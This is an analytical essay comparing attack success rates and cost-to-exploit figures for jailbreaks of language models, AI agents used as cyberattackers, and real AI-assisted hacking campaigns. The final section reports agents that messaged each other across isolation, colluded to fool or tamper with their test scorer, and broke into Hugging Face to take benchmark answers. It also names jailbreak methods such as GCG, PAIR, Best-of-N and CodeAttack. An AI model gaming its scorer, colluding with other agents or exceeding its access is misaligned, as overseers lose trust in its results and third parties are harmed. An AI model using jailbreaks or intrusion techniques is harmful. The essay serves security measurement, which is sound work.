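The jailbreak counts avoid the problem. None of 1,000 random candidates worked on Claude or GPT, so their success rate there is at most about 0.3 percent. The rate on Grok is 6.3 percent, at least 21 times as high. Expert-guided candidates work at most 0.6 percent of the time on Claude or GPT and 77 percent of the time on Grok, which is at least 128 times as often. Many of the expert-guided candidates resemble each other, so the 0.6 percent limit is less certain than it looks, but the gap between the models is very large for both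 sets of candidates.

### What an expert adds

Because the expert made only 500 candidates, the totals understate how much the guidance helped.

| Model | Random hit rate | Expert-guided hit rate | Increase | Candidates per jailbreak, random | Candidates per jailbreak, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77.0% | 12.2 times | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46.2% | 25.7 times | 56 | 2.2 |

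Expert guidance helped more against Gemini, the harder of the two to exploit, than against Grok. Grok's hit rate was 3.5 times Gemini's under random search but only 1.7 times with expert guidance. The ratio between two models' exploit costs therefore depends partly on the attacker.

FAR.AI publishes dollar figures only for random search, which sent at least 40,000 requests to Grok for about $3,650, or at most about 9 cents each on average. At that price, someone with the expert's list would pay less than $10 for a full test of 103 requests, most of it for checking that a jailbreak is reliable rather than finding one. That figure leaves out the red-teamer's time and the years of experience behind the choices, neither of which Timm and colleagues report.

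Expert guidance mostly raised success rates where random search had already found weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, success rates under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the order was nearly the same. Random search may therefore be a reasonable way to find where a model is weak, even though it greatly overstates what a skilled attacker would pay. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any model or domain, and Timm and colleagues expect that a tailored set would find more.

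### Attacks that adapt

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost and fixed every candidate in advance. They allowed follow-up messages, but the wording could not depend on the model's replies.

The first stage alone took 240,000 requests across the four models. If an adaptive search needed 100 attempts for each of those requests (a made-up figure), the stage would take 24 million attempts and cost over $2 million at 9 cents each. FAR.AI could not reasonably spend that on a leaderboard, but an attacker may be able to afford the same kind of search because they don't have to survey four models with 1,500 candidates. A person who wants one jailbreak for one model might run it on 40 requests, which would take 4,000 attempts and cost $360 at the same rates.

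The exclusion matters most for the strongest models, because fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against them. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a matter of weeks. Three 40-hour weeks at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $12,000, less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a lower bound. The two figures are consistent because the bound covers only attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit and draw from its candidates. Davies, whose team had tested earlier models from most of the leading companies, reported that the team had eventually jailbroken every one.

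Gleave has nonetheless become more optimistic about defence after a decade of work on such attacks. He thinks that, with the right technology, defenders have the advantage in preventing language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating over thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. His optimism doesn't extend to requests whose answers have both harmful and legitimate uses.

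### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

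The standard sets no minimum cost. Timm and colleagues justify the standard on the grounds that developers have publicly described the necessary defences and already use them in products, so a model that fails is behind its competitors. This avoids having to decide how many dollars would be enough to stop a terrorist, but it ties the standard to current practice, and a model with poor safeguards could pass if every developer's safeguards were poor.

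FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A developer with a contract at stake would then have a reason to block the listed techniques in particular. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerabilities found this way are easy to patch, and plan to revise the list. Between revisions, a model could rise in the ranking without becoming harder to break by other means.

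The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer, even without a jailbreak. But Gleave says that when he asked the same model how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biological risk and passed him to a less capable model. A service that refused everything would score best on cost to exploit, so a buyer also needs to know how often a model refuses harmless questions.

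Rankings of this kind can change within weeks. F5, a company that sells security products, published a separate ranking in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) that, like FAR.AI's, placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later, undated edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, placed the newer Grok 4.7 third. After the update from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the model had none of the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found earlier, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as before in each of the other domains.

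### Why $10.21 and $58 cannot be compared

Both figures are in dollars, and both come from attacks on language models.

| | ACE: $10.21 | FAR.AI: $58 |
|---|---|---|
| System | An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.5 with its vendor's safeguards, answering in text without tools |
| Breach | Not defined in the announcement | One jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain |
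| Method | An autonomous attacker | Random draws from a fixed list of known techniques |
| Unit | Mean token spending by the attacker | Total spending divided by jailbreaks found |

Changing only the definition of a breach could reverse the order. Timm and colleagues sent Grok the 180 technical requests ten times each without any jailbreak, and it gave harmful help at least once for 15 of them. At 9 cents per attempt, those 1,800 attempts would cost about $162, or roughly $11 per request answered. Grok answered 7 of 36 requests in the radiological and nuclear domain, at less than $5 each, and 4 of 36 in explosives, at about $8 each. By this definition, breaching Grok costs less than Haiku's $10.21 in those two domains and slightly more overall, although neither model's safeguards have changed.

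The attack method matters as much. FAR.AI's attacker never adapted its approach to the target. ACE's may have adapted to each agent, as the attackers that Fabraix sells do. An adaptive attacker might break Grok for much less than $58, and an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's list might spend much more than $10.21 to break the Haiku agent, or might never break it.

The figures also enter the payoff formula in different places. FAR.AI's $58 is a one-time cost, because the attacker can keep using a universal jailbreak until the vendor blocks it. It adds about 6 cents to each of 1,000 harmful requests. The ACE announcement doesn't say whether an attack that works once will work again on the same agent, or on another company's agent with the same model. If it does, $10.21 is also a one-time cost, and an attacker could spread it over many victims. If the attacker has to start over each time,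 breaching 1,000 agents would cost $10,210.

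## How cost figures compare with attack success rates

Suppose an attempt on system A costs $5 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while an attempt on system B costs $0.10 and succeeds 2 percent of the time. An attacker needs five attempts on average to breach A, for a total of $25, and 50 attempts to breach B, for a total of $5. B looks ten times as safe as A by attack success rate, but it costs one fifth as much to breach because each attempt is so much cheaper.

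Which system is easier to breach depends on what the attacker runs out of first.

| Attacker's limit | Chance of breaching A | Chance of breaching B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 18% |
| $5 | 20% | 64% |
| $25 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 attempt | 20% | 2% |
| 10 attempts | 89% | 18% |
| 50 attempts | over 99.9% | 64% |

At every budget shown, the attacker does better against B than against A. But if both vendors close an account after ten attempts and the attacker can't open another, A is the weaker system. When attempts cost the same on both systems, ranking them by success rate or by cost to exploit gives the same order.

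### A rate is one point on a curve

Measuring an attack success rate at every budget, instead of at just one, produces a curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define such a curve for AI agents working on test tasks. If *κᵢ* is the number of tokens that run *i* had used when it first succeeded, the height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

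*S*(*t*) = (number of runs with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*) / (number of runs)

A run that never succeeds counts only in the denominator of the success rate. The budget can also be measured in dollars or attempts. In a jailbreak test that counts attempts, *S*(1) is the single-attempt success rate and *S*(100) is the share of requests that succeed within 100 attempts.

An attack success rate measured at one number of attempts doesn't determine the rate at other numbers. Suppose that 10 percent of single attempts succeed across a set of harmful requests. If every request has a 10 percent chance on each independent attempt, about 99.5 percent of the requests will have succeeded at least once after 50 attempts each. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, the figure after 50 attempts is still 10 percent.

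Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar difference in practice. They tested 100 harmful requests while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests became much more varied. Two settings with the same average can therefore have very different success rates after repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The same analogy applies to comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate.

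Attack success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models and found success rates from 2.19 to 64.91 percent when the attacker sent a single message. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, the rates ranged from 7.89 to 88.30 percent. Some of that increase may come from sending more messages rather than from adapting.

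### Equal success at unequal cost

When attackers can keep trying, success rates often approach 100 percent and no longer distinguish between systems. In 2025 the company PRISM Eval reported that its automated attacker reached a 100 percent success rate on 37 of 41 language models, although the number of attempts needed varied more than 300-fold between models. If each attempt cost one cent and the easiest model took one attempt, the hardest would cost more than $3 to break. Similarly, the two jailbreaks by Davies and his team count as one success each, although one took 10 minutes and the other over seven hours.

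Ehghaghi and colleagues measured success and effort in the same runs. They attacked ten open models with a set of 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten queries per request. For a limit of λ queries, they calculate

risk(λ) = trials that succeed within λ queries / all trials

computation(λ) = average operations per trial, up to the first success or the limit

and plot risk against computation as λ increases. They used ready-made templates, GCG, and an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. All three attacks succeeded every time against the untuned version of an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3. But reaching a 50 percent success rate took 9.2 trillion operations with templates, 11.2 trillion with PAIR and 59.3 trillion with GCG.

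Their results also show that a model with a lower attack success rate can take less computation to attack. Under GCG, the success rate was 67 percent against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model with extra safety training, and 73 percent against Qwen2.5-7B. Reaching 50 percent success took 189 trillion operations against SafeRL and 400 trillion against Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of that difference comes from the size of the models. By the paper's formula, a GCG step with 100-token prompts takes about 105 trillion operations on a 4-billion-parameter model and 183 trillion on a 7-billion-parameter one. The two totals therefore equal about 1.8 and 2.2 steps. An attacker running GCG needs more compute to attack the larger model, but a developer shouldn't attribute the extra compute to better safeguards.

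Comparing SafeRL with the original Qwen3-4B avoids this problem, because both have 4 billion parameters.

| Attack | Success rate, original | Success rate, SafeRL | Trillion operations to reach 50%, original | Trillion operations to reach 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |

The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate but raised GCG's. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strings of characters unlike anything a person would write. Against PAIR, the original model is more resistant at small budgets but SafeRL is more resistant at large ones, so a tester who stopped early would have picked the wrong model for a defender facing persistent attackers.

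The average also hides differences between types of harm. Under the template attack, the computation needed to reach 50 percent against SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories. Requests about cybercrime were among those that needed the least, and requests for harassment needed the most.

More computation doesn't always help the attacker. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a model with half a billion parameters and tried them on one with 8 billion, the success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15 percent. The attack avoided the computation needed to optimise against the larger model, but its success rate didn't reach 50 percent with any amount of computation tested.

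In other cases, the success rate was enough to reveal the problem. The developers of Tulu 3 trained it first to imitate good answers, then to produce answers people preferred, and finally with automatically checked rewards. Over these stages, the success rate of the template attack rose from 50 to 67 to 90 percent, and the computation needed to reach 50 percent success fell from 52.4 to 40.9 to 25.7 trillion operations. Either measure would have shown the developers that the later training made the model easier to jailbreak.

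### Attacks under equal budgets

A success rate can also mislead someone choosing between attacks, because researchers often give a new method more attempts than the older methods they compare it with. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) re-ran 11 jailbreak methods with the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request, though methods with a fixed set of templates stopped once they had tried them all. It tested the methods on five models from 2024 and 2025, using the same 200 requests as Ehghaghi and colleagues.

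The ranking of attack methods changed with the number of calls allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and discards the weak ones, succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which keeps sending randomly altered versions of the request, succeeded on 43.5 percent. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led with 96.0 percent to TAP's 91.5 percent.

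Best-of-N still used more calls, averaging 27.4 per request, including failed requests, compared with 16.2 for TAP. Dividing by the success rates gives 28.5 calls per successful request for Best-of-N and 17.7 for TAP. But TAP also incurs the cost of running an attacker model. If that adds more than about 61 percent to the price of each call, TAP costs more per success than Best-of-N.

The same problem affects ReNeLLM, the method that did best overall. It succeeded on 98.7 percent of requests with an average of 3.9 calls to the target. However, before sending each prompt, ReNeLLM has its attacker model rewrite it until it passes an internal check. This is why He and colleagues report the attacker's calls separately. None of the methods that used an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

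Simple methods did surprisingly well. CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a programming task, has only eight templates but succeeded on 90.7 percent of requests on average. One template succeeded on 62 percent of requests against Llama 3.1 8B with a single call. The number of calls therefore doesn't indicate how sophisticated an attacker is.

Even when every attack has the same limit, the choice of attack can change which of two systems looks more secure. PAIR succeeded on 78.5 percent of requests against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 30.5 percent against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5 percent against GPT-4o and 71.0 percent against gpt-oss-120b. A buyer who saw results for only one attack would therefore choose a different system depending on which attack it was. Adding prices couldn't settle which system to choose unless the tester had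 tried both attacks.

### AI systems as the attackers

Budgets matter just as much when an AI agent attacks ordinary software. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on Cybench, a set of 39 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried the full set three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run. They also used the finished runs of DeepSeek v4 Flash to work out what would have happened with a $0.80 limit.

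| Model | Limit per run | Success rate | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.14 |

The costs in the table are total spending divided by the number of successful runs. The paper's figures are three times as high, such as $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8, apparently because Kassianik and colleagues divided the cost of all three passes by the average number of challenges solved in one pass. The reported total for Opus, $94.58, is too high for a single pass, which could have cost at most $81.90 under the $2.10 limit. The ratios between models are the same with either method.

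DeepSeek Flash with the lower limit and Opus both succeed about 76 percent of the time, but Opus costs about three times as much per success. An attacker choosing between them would learn very little from the success rates. When both models have the $2.10 limit, DeepSeek succeeds more often than Opus and still costs less than half as much per success.

Cost can be just as misleading without the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the cheapest attacker in the table at $0.14 per successful run, but it refused 106 of its 117 runs. The figure is low because refusals cost almost nothing and the other 11 runs all succeeded. Someone who budgeted $0.14 per challenge would see most challenges go unattempted. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol's success rate rose to 87.2 percent, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the runs.

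Raising the spending limit helped some models much more than others. In one comparison, raising it from $0.80 to $2.10 increased Opus's success rate from 55.6 to 74.4 percent, but GPT-5.5's only from 91.5 to 94.0 percent. On a separate set of defensive tasks, in which agents investigated a simulated break-in, doubling DeepSeek Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. When results change this little with the spending limit, reporting a single rate loses little information.

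The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect over a much wider range. It built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If each attempt had been capped at 10 million tokens, every model would have had a success rate of zero, even if it had started again after each failure.

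AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on the same network and found that three were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, while the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off much lower. For the three still improving, the result at 100 million tokens is a lower bound on what they would achieve with a larger budget.

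These results also come from a simulated network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, as AISI notes. This sets the expected penalty in the payoff formula to zero, so the token budget doesn't account for penalties that a real attacker might face.

A larger budget can raise both the success rate and the cost per success. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If every failed run uses its full budget, each success requires an average of at most 40 million tokens with the smaller budget and at least 117 million with the larger one. An attacker who can start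 over would do better with short runs, provided short runs can solve the task. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens.

AISI and Irregular therefore calculated the cost per success at several budgets. The cost was high when runs were too short to succeed, fell as the budget grew, and rose again once most of the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success estimates what an efficient attacker would pay. A defender who wants to know whether an attack is possible at all needs the success rate at the largest budget.

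The budget also affects estimates of how quickly AI attackers are improving. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best current models. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Anyone who tracks progress with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate both how capable attackers are and how fast they are improving.

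### When a success rate is the better figure

A cost to exploit is most useful when an attacker pays for each attempt and can keep trying. Some attackers pay only once. Suppose someone plants a prompt injection on a web page, a million AI agents read it, and 0.1 percent of them obey. The expected number of breaches is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

If the page cost $20 to plant (a made-up figure), each of the 1,000 breaches cost the attacker 2 cents. A defence that halves the success rate prevents 500 breaches and raises the cost per breach to 4 cents. The attacker still spends $20 in total, and someone who gains a dollar per breach would plant the page either way. The defender learns much more from the drop in breaches than from the rise in cost per breach.

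The expected number of breaches is 1,000 whether or not the agents behave independently, but the range of likely outcomes is different in each case. If each agent has an independent 0.1 percent chance of obeying, the number of breaches will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. But if all the agents run on the same model, the page might work on every agent or on none. There would then be a 0.1 percent chance of a million breaches, and otherwise there would be none. A tester who reports the rate should therefore say whether it comes from one injection tested many times or from many different ones.

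Very low breach rates also matter with a million agents. By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a breach show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 expected breaches. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is below one would take about 3 million attempts without a breach. At a cent per attempt, the two tests cost $30 and $30,000.

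Success rates are often much cheaper to measure than a whole curve. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set of short hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. A developer checking every new version of a model may only be able to afford a few thousand single attempts, but those may be enough for this purpose. If the attacks, the judge and the cost per attempt stay the same, a rise in the success rate means the new version is cheaper to break with those attacks.

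A developer can measure an attack success rate without making assumptions about prices. The rate also applies directly when the system limits the number of attempts. If an agent locks an account after three suspicious messages, the attacker gets three attempts per account, and the owner needs to know how often three attempts are enough.

Attack success rates from different studies may still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates support a conclusion about relative safety only if they measure comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The definition of success, the mix of harmful requests and the attack conditions must match closely enough to support the claim being made. The same is true of cost figures.

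### What to publish

A tester can serve both purposes by publishing the success rate and the cost per success at several budgets. In this invented example, an adaptive attacker makes 1,000 runs against a shop's refund agent, at $0.10 per attempt. Each run ends when it succeeds or reaches 200 attempts, and the tester uses the same runs to calculate the results for lower limits.

| Limit per run | Successful runs | Success rate | Total spending | Cost per success |
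|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt ($0.10) | 2 | 0.2% | $100 | $50 |
| 10 attempts ($1) | 40 | 4% | $983 | $25 |
| 50 attempts ($5) | 150 | 15% | $4,603 | $31 |
| 200 attempts ($20) | 350 | 35% | $15,753 | $45 |

If the shop permanently blocks anyone after ten attempts, about 4 percent of attackers will get a refund. If attackers can open new accounts for free, they do best to start over after about ten attempts, and each refund costs them about $25, which the shop can compare with the value of a refund. If prices halve, the last two columns also halve, but the success rates stay the same.

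The table is useful only with a description of the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend stating the test's rules and comparing models at the same budgets. For an attack on an AI system, the rules include the system's version and safeguards, what counts as a breach, how the tester judged success, whether the attacker could adapt, and when a run ended. The tester should also separately list calls to the target, the attacker's tokens, and human hours, with the prices and their date, so that someone with different costs can recalculate the dollar figures.

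The results should include the outcome for each goal or request, because a 35 percent success rate could mean that a third of the goals are easy or that attacks on every goal sometimes succeed. They should also show whether the success rate was still rising at the largest budget. In the shop's case, the last 150 attempts per run added 200 successes, so the 650 failed runs don't show that the agent can withstand a longer attack.

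## Whether real attackers weigh cost against gain

Even an accurate cost to exploit predicts attacks only if attackers compare it with what they stand to gain. Researchers can rarely watch attackers decide, so most of the evidence comes from which flaws they use and how long they keep using them. That evidence fits the assumption fairly well for criminals who attack ordinary computers in bulk. There is much less evidence for spies and saboteurs. One attack in 2026 came from AI agents that did not have to pay for it.

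### The work-averse attacker

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier findings that web attackers concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. The paper attributes this to the cost of developing an exploit, which is high compared with the cost of continuing to use one. An attacker therefore does best to keep an old exploit until it no longer earns enough. Security advice, by contrast, often assumes that attackers will eventually exploit every flaw they can.

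In their model, owners patch their machines at a steady rate λ. If an exploit works at first on a share θ of *N* machines, the number still open to it after a time *t* is

*N*θe^(−λ*t*).

Suppose an exploit works on 100,000 machines, and owners take six months to update 90 percent of them. A new exploit for the updated version would cost $20,000 and earn the attacker 50 cents for each machine it adds, so the attacker should wait until owners have updated 40,000 machines, which takes about 40 days. An exploit for a second flaw in the old version would never pay, because it would add no machines.

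Allodi and colleagues derive three main predictions: attackers who target large numbers of machines will use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and take more than 100 days to move on to a new exploit.

The researchers tested these predictions on records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers over up to three years. Each of the 2,324,500 observations pairs an attack with a later one on the same computers. (The paper's subtitle mentions two million attack signatures, but a signature is the pattern by which security software recognises an attack, and the records contained only 1,573 different ones.)

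The later attack usually exploited the same flaw as the earlier one. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than a repeat only after around 800 days, and even after 1,000 days about 20 percent of attacks were repeats. For plug-ins, attackers who switched were more likely to pick a flaw in a different version than a second flaw in the same version, as the model predicts. The results for servers were unclear.

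For Internet Explorer, the order was the reverse of the prediction. Allodi and colleagues traced this to one pair of flaws in version 7 whose published exploit code was nearly identical. Without that pair, the order matched the prediction. They looked for this explanation only after seeing the contrary result, but it's a reasonable one, because an exploit that takes almost no work to develop is worth having even if it reaches few additional machines.

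Their statistical model is weaker evidence. It predicts how many machines an attack hits from the delay since the previous attack, how easy the flaw is to exploit, and how much control the flaw gives the attacker. The model explains about 13 percent of the variation, but most of that comes from control variables such as the victim's country. Without those control variables, these three predictors explain 1.7 percent.

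One result also has to be read generously to support the model. When the second flaw was easy to exploit, attacks hit about 37 percent fewer machines. Allodi and colleagues expected fewer, because an exploit that costs less to build needs fewer victims to recover that cost. But an attacker who has already built the exploit has no reason to stop once it breaks even. Lower costs might instead make small campaigns worthwhile, which would reduce the average number of machines hit and still fit the model.

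The same pattern could have other causes. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write exploits, and they are short of time. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete on underground markets. Attackers may also have trouble finding suppliers for every part of an attack. Symantec's products could record only the attacks they recognised, so the data may overstate how long attackers stick with old exploits.

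The study is therefore good evidence that mass attackers rarely replace an exploit that still works. It doesn't show that they calculate profits, or even that they want money, since revenue in the model can be admiration on a hacker forum.

Allodi and colleagues collected their data in July 2013, when exploits were expensive to develop. They note that if the development cost falls to zero, their model reduces to an attacker who exploits everything. AI agents that write exploits for a few dollars bring that case closer. A defender who leaves flaws unpatched because attackers have ignored them in the past is relying on a cost that may be disappearing.

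So far, criminals seem to avoid unnecessary work. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, and hackers are adding AI to their existing methods rather than trying to automate an attack from scratch.

### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents, and could watch hackers using them. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, a Reuters investigation by Satter, describes the most active hacker, who wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left nearly all the work to the agents. From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and succeeded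 at more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. With 1,200 targets and 100 breaches, that is

- $5,000 / 1,200 = $4.17 per target
- $5,000 / 100 = $50 per breach.

The agents failed on about eleven targets out of twelve. Those failures cost around $4,580, but the campaign can still be profitable if the successes bring in enough. If a breach is worth $200, each target has an expected gain of $16.67 and costs $4.17, so the campaign makes a profit of $15,000. At $50 per breach it breaks even, and at $30 it loses $2,000.

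The true cost was probably higher. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, says NorForge cautioned that it had no usage records and that the estimate covers only the AI, not the whole operation. If the hacker also spent 60 hours on the campaign at $50 an hour (made-up figures), the cost per breach would rise to $80.

Nobody outside the operation knows what the breaches were worth. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which could later be used to steal money. But the home appliance company SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker reached only a separate site with product support information, and Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took from anyone. If 95 of the 100 breaches were worthless, the other five would have to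 bring in an average of $1,000 each to cover the cost of the tokens.

The campaign therefore confirms that an attack on real companies can cost as little as the simulated attacks, but not that it was profitable. It is also unclear whether the hacker assessed targets individually. At $4.17 per target there is little reason to, because five minutes spent thinking about each website would cost the same for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour. A rational attacker with such cheap tools attacks first and finds out afterwards which victims are worth something, so a small company can't count on being too unimportant to attack.

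Attackers have more reason to estimate gain after they break in. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) summarises an Anthropic report on a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for almost every step of an extortion campaign. The criminal's instructions included a scheme for prioritising targets. Claude also tried to estimate *V* directly, by analysing victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. The criminal could only get those records by breaking in.

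### Goals other than money

In April 2025 hackers took control of a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and opened it fully for nearly four hours. Anadolu Agency's *Norway security service says pro-Russian hackers behind dam sabotage* (2025) reports that the extra water caused no damage. A video of the control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram on the day of the attack. The head of Norway's security service said such operations are meant to influence people and cause fear.

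The attack wasn't irrational. The hackers got national attention, and the dam's technical manager thought they had probably got in through a weak password, which would have cost them very little. Valuing the attack by what a thief could earn from a valve would have missed that attention and put *V* at zero.

An attacker with a non-monetary goal can be as careful about costs as one who wants money. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Reports First Known AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group relied mainly on freely available tools instead of previously unknown flaws, which are expensive to find or buy. An irrational attacker would choose an expensive method when a cheaper one worked just as well, or keep spending after the goal had lost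 its value.

This distinction matters because the premise becomes true by definition if an analyst infers *V* from what an attacker spent. Every attack then looks worthwhile, and the model predicts nothing. But some predictions don't depend on *V*. A rational attacker should switch to a cheaper route when one appears, whatever their goal. The spying campaign fits that prediction, but a single case can't show that states in general behave this way.

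Attackers who want status fit this model less well. Breaking into a system thought to be secure earns more admiration than breaking into an easy one, so a defence that raises the cost may also raise *V*. Hobbyists may also enjoy the work. A tester might price 100 hours of expert labour at $5,000, but someone who would have spent those evenings on the puzzle anyway may regard the attack as free.

### Using a budget instead of a profit condition

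When nobody can put a figure on *V*, a defender can still compare the cost with the attacker's budget, but this works differently from the profit condition. Suppose an attack consists of many cheap, independent attempts, with an average cost to exploit of *C*. An attacker with a budget of *B* succeeds with a probability of about

1 − e^(−*B*/*C*).

| Average cost to exploit | Chance of success within the budget |
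|---|---|
| Equal to the budget | 63% |
| 5 times the budget | 18% |
| 20 times the budget | 5% |
| 100 times the budget | 1% |

If finding a jailbreak costs $200,000 on average, an attacker with only $20,000 still has almost a 10 percent chance of finding one before the money runs out. The average cost would have to be about $2 million to reduce that chance to 1 percent. Even then, if 50 groups with $20,000 each tried independently, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

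An attacker seeking profit would not attack at those odds, because the expected cost far exceeds the gain, but one who cares only about the goal may spend their whole budget anyway. A budget limit can therefore replace the profit condition only if the defender decides what chance of a successful attack is acceptable, and the cost usually has to far exceed the budget.

An attacker can run out of time before running out of money. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) points out that a spy has to finish before the secret loses its value. An attack meant to influence a vote on a new law has a similar deadline. A defence that adds three weeks may stop such an attack even if it adds only $100 to the attack's cost.

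A state's budget is usually too large to be a useful limit, so the cost of its cheapest alternative is more informative. An intelligence service that could spend $10 million on an attack has no reason to spend even $1 million if it can get the same documents from an employee for $50,000 at no greater risk.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The usual meanings of cost and gain are hard to apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which grew out of joint efforts to fool or tamper with the program that scored their test. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, a finding that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also published.

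dyb notes that the agents obtained access that would have been worth a great deal to a thief, yet took only five datasets of benchmark answers. These had no market value and were worth something only inside the test, where they might improve the agents' scores. Anyone estimating *V* from black-market prices would have concluded that nobody would bother to take them.

The cost had two parts, borne by different parties, and the first was computing. According to Hugging Face's own account, as dyb reports it, the intrusion took 17,613 actions over four and a half days, and most of them achieved nothing. OpenAI paid for those actions, although it did not want the attack. Doubling the price of tokens would have doubled OpenAI's bill without giving the agents any reason to stop.

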